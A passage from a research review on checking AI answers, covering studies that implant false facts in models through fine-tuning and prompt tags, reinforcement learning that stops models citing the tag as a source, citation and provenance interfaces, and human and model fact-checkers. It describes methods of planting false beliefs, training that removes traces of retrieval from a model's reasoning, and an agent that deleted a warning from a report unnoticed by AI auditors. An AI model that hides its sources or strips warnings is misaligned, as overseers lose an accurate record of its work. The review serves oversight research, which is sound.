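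Training on synthetic documents can also make a model bring up the implanted fact in answers to loosely related questions. A model trained on a false history of the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this effect. The effect still matters for the experiment, because an implanted warranty term could influence answers that the original term never affected.

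### A model that treats its prompt as memory

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any fact in a special prompt tag as its own knowledge. Each training document presupposed a fact, which was stated in the tag before the document. After training, they put a new false fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

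The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts from the same generator as the training facts, it rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On facts from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to 0.6 with 4,000.

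In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. Asked how old the company was, the model wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" and correctly subtracted 1995 from 2023. An overseer who checked only the arithmetic would miss that the model had presented a date from the prompt as a memory. This is the reverse of the hard case, in which the model cites a document for a fact it recalled from memory.

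The implanted facts held up less well when challenged. When questions assumed the true fact, models trained separately on each false fact kept to the false one more often in every class of plausibility. The same was true when a user twice insisted that the model was wrong. The model also did poorly on events after the end of the training data, though Slocum and colleagues had found these the easiest to implant. Having no earlier knowledge of such an event, it tended to say that the information came from its prompt.

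The results also varied by model. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but mostly by following the tag and saying so. In at most 20% of cases, it acted on them without citing the prompt.

To reduce such mentions, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or prompt as the source in its answer or reasoning. This raised the belief rate, which on some tests matched that of separate training for each fact. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so, as they point out, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without treating the fact any differently.

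A sentence such as "the provided facts state" gives an overseer an accurate record of what the model retrieved. Training against such sentences removes that record from the model's reasoning, even though the model might still be following the tag as an instruction.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for evidence unaffected by the reward. They used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, a false fact in the tag raised the count well above its usual level. In the trained models, a false fact produced a similar count to a true one, both before and after reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the models weren't internally representing the fact as false. It is weaker evidence that they treated the fact as their own knowledge, because a model can follow an instruction without representing it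 as true or false, and the lens can miss information that a model uses.

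## Whether the split helps the people and models that check answers

A retrieval record is worth building only if checkers catch more errors with it. A direct test would use answers with known errors, some in what the model retrieved and some in how it used what it retrieved. One group of checkers would judge the final answers, another would check retrieval and use separately, and the researchers would count the errors each group missed. No one appears to have published such a comparison, with people or with models as the checkers. Existing experiments vary what checkers see and measure their speed, trust or accuracy.

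### References to the data behind a text

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had models write basketball reports from tables of statistics. The model names a field in the table wherever a number belongs, and a program copies in the value. A reader can hover over the number to see where it came from.

In one study, 60 people each checked four reports, two with references to data fields and two without. The researchers planted one wrong number in some reports by pointing a reference at a different field with a similar value. People spotted the errors equally often with and without references, but with them they decided 20% faster (1.98 minutes instead of 2.50) and felt 5% more confident. *Attribute First, then Generate* also found that precise references save time.

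The words around a correct reference can still be wrong. A report could give the right score and name the wrong winner.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people the calculation as well as the data. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their shopping carts. Hovering over that percentage shows that the system selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second percentage from the first.

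In two experiments with 90 people each, participants saw claims with these citations, with computer code or with no explanation. When every claim was correct, people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. When some were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. An overseer would want this pattern, but the experiments measured ratings and didn't test whether people gain more from seeing the data or the calculation.

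### Citations that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with links from other people's questions.

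Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, adding a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but if the citation was random, trust dropped by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. They don't report whether that difference is statistically significant.

The valid citations are more worrying because they also made people trust the answers more. The researchers found them by running a web search on the chatbot's finished answer, so none of them could have been the source of that answer.

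Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so the study doesn't show what happens when people read the cited page. People who checked gave lower ratings, perhaps because they were already suspicious. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73).

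Other studies find that people rarely open cited sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates among the chatbots studied. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in browsing data that 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview led to a click on a source the overview cited.

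### Evidence with and without an explanation

Two experiments come closer to separating retrieval from use, because they showed people sources, an explanation, both or neither.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. The sources were links to real and mostly accurate pages. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge 20 claims each, some with passages from Wikipedia, some with an explanation from GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people gave the right answer, depending on whether the AI was right:

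| What people saw | Kim and colleagues, AI right | Kim and colleagues, AI wrong | Si and colleagues, AI right | Si and colleagues, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% | 87% | 35% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79% | 54% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 87% | 43% |

Kim and colleagues always showed the AI's answer. Si and colleagues revealed it only through the explanation, which partly accounts for the higher scores in their last column. In both experiments, people who had the sources did worse on the AI's wrong answers when they also had an explanation. The drop from 54% to 43% is based on only 16 people per group, and Si and colleagues don't report it as statistically significant.

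Explanations helped when the AI was right, so whether to show them depends on how often it is right. If people behaved the same way at every level of AI accuracy, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time, based on Kim and colleagues' experiment, or 58%, based on the other. But this comparison assumes that rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. An overseer who worries mainly about missed errors might withhold the explanation even when the model is much more accurate than that.

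A split check would have people judge the evidence before they see the explanation. That order might keep the explanation from influencing how they read the sources, but neither study used it, and it remains untested.

Sources help only those who read them, and 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. They also took about twice as long across all questions. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the sources.

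Participants caught some errors of use without opening anything. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. When explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, participants were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanations were consistent.

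### Experts checking research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 test claims among the reports' other claims, 120 of them with a planted error. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 test claims had no planted error, so the specialists must have accepted more than a quarter of the planted errors.

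The specialists then reviewed the work of AI checkers. When a checker disagreed with the current label, it submitted a verdict with evidence and reasons, and the specialist decided which side had the stronger case. After three rounds, the labels were 90.9% correct. Specialists adopted a correct verdict from the AI in 22.4% of cases and were misled by a wrong one in 2.8%.

People therefore seem better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors unaided. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, because the AI checkers got stronger each round and the specialists became more familiar with the claims.

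A more detailed record doesn't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 NASA researchers an interface that broke answers and papers into claims and evidence. It marked unsupported claims in the answers and claims in the papers that the answers had left out. The researchers edited one AI-written draft with this interface and another with ordinary citations.

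Participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but how much they edited the AI's draft did not differ significantly between interfaces. The similarity between the draft and their edited version, where 1 means no edits, was 0.75 with the new interface and 0.73 with citations. This score counts changed words, so it doesn't measure whether participants corrected the errors that mattered. They also found the new interface harder to use, and time pressure was the most common theme in their comments about relying on the draft.

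### Model checkers

By measuring each stage of a fact-checking system separately, a developer can find out which one to fix. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence through a system with a search stage, a model that judges the claim, and a set of rules that test the model's verdict. They began with small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. A single search supplied everything needed for 226 of 228 claims, yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of these. It reached no decision on 15 of them, and the rules overturned its decision on the other 18.

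The more elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. A developer who saw only the wrong answers might still have added more searching. With the full collections, however, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the search methods recovered the loss.

The rules are a kind of split check, since one of them requires a passage that agrees with the verdict. On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points to 65.0%. Checks on separate steps can also reject good answers.

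*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison for model judges. It tested four judges on 150 claims that each had evidence on both sides, so the correct verdict was always "conflicting". The judges still picked a side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases. When Xu asked two of them in a fresh context whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

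Having a judge list the evidence in one context and give its verdict in another cut these failures by about half. But for one judge, the share of one-sided cases that it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. The experiment split a judge's own work, so it didn't test whether the judge could find errors in another model's record and reasoning.

Developers can lose the benefit of separate checks by averaging the results. For example, a warranty answer with perfect quotations but the wrong expiry date could still get a fairly high average score. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge's separate scores helped when the program used them to sort candidate answers into groups, but not when it added them into one number. The test used only one small model and one small judge.

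Several models often share the work on longer reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's output with its inputs. In a system called AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the model that coordinates the others. About 31% of those were made-up content, and the rest were citation mistakes. One of the paper's error categories covers statements that rely on an input without citing it, which an overseer would call an unrecorded input.

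### How false records change the number of missed errors

A record of the model's steps could help reviewers catch more errors. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a retrieval error and another 100 contain an error of use. A reviewer who reads only the final answers catches half of the errors and misses 100. A second reviewer uses the record to check retrieval and use separately, catches 90% of the retrieval errors and 70% of the errors of use, and misses 10 + 30 = 40.

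Now suppose that the retrieval record is false for 30% of the errors of each kind, and that all of these slip past the second reviewer. That is 60 missed errors. Of the remaining 140, the reviewer misses 7 retrieval errors and 21 errors of use, for a total of 88. If f is the share of errors with a false record, the number missed is

200f + 40(1 − f) = 40 + 160f.

| | All records true | 10% false | 30% false | 37.5% false |
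|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of final answers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer of separate steps | 40 | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| Perfect reviewer of separate steps | 0 | 20 | 60 | 75 |

If 30% of the records were false, even a reviewer who never made a mistake would miss 60 errors. The ordinary reviewer would miss slightly fewer, 56, if only 10% of the records were false. If more than 37.5% were false, the ordinary reviewer would do better to ignore the record and judge the final answers.

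All of these rates are assumptions, and published rates of unfaithful citation vary too much between tests to give a realistic value for f. The example also assumes that each wrong answer has exactly one error and that false records are equally common among easy and hard errors. A false record might not hide every error, since a reviewer can notice a wrong sum whatever its source. But a convincing record could also make a reviewer check the final answer less carefully, as the explanations did in the experiments with people.

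The calculation leaves out false alarms. If two checks each independently rejected 5% of the 800 correct answers, together they would reject 78, compared with 40 for a single check.

### Evidence that was left out

Even an accurate record can mislead, because it lists only what the model retrieved. In the earlier example of the registered device, the model left out the lines that gave a third year of cover. Its answer could still pass tests of citation faithfulness, because the facts it quoted were genuine and led to that answer.

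People are bad at noticing such gaps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who looked for errors in written reasoning found omissions the hardest to detect. The study suggests that readers assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. Si and colleagues also found that people judged claims less accurately when the search had missed some of the necessary evidence.

Models that check answers have the same weakness. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an AI agent used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and removed a warning about this from a research report. All three AI auditors missed the removal. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people audited five AI-written papers and found that the numbers were almost always right but some claims were too broad. One paper drew a conclusion about linear classifiers in general after testing only one. A program that compares sentences with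 a list of approved claims can't catch this if the approved claim is already too broad.

Confirming that a quoted value exists is not enough either. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), most unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents are real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only searches the agent's files for the number will accept nearly all of these misattributed values.

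Finding omitted evidence requires searching beyond the record. Huang and colleagues' checker does this for each claim. With GPT-4.1, it was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. At those rates, a report with 300 claims would cost $348 to check one claim at a time, or $63 in groups of ten. The human work was much more expensive, taking over 400 hours for all 944 claims.

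### When checking the outcome is enough

Separate checks also take up a reviewer's time. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people took 2.5 minutes per claim when given passages and 1.0 minute when given only an explanation. If checking both steps took the second reviewer twice as long as reading the final answer, they would check only 500 of the 1,000 answers in the same time. Even with true records, they would then catch 80 errors and miss 120, which is more than the reviewer of final answers would miss. Precise quotations could reverse this by making each check quicker.

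More computation doesn't guarantee fewer errors. On two tasks, the multi-agent system *ScientistCrew* used about ninety times as many output tokens as a single agent, but both averaged 1.5 errors per paper. The comparison covers only four papers.

When someone can easily verify an answer, it is often better to check only the answer. If the manufacturer has a reliable database of which devices are covered, a company can look up the serial number and compare the result with the assistant's answer. This catches retrieval errors, errors of use and omitted evidence, and a false record of how the assistant reached its answer can't affect it. It doesn't show whether the assistant got a correct answer by luck, but that matters little if the company looks up every device.

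*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that tests built around short, verifiable answers don't carry over to long reports that make many claims. A report can also score well for overall quality even when individual citations can't be verified.

A company with a reliable coverage database could run the missing comparison. It could give the same warranty answers to two groups of staff, with one group checking only the conclusions and the other checking the documents and the arithmetic separately. It could then use the database to count the errors each group missed.
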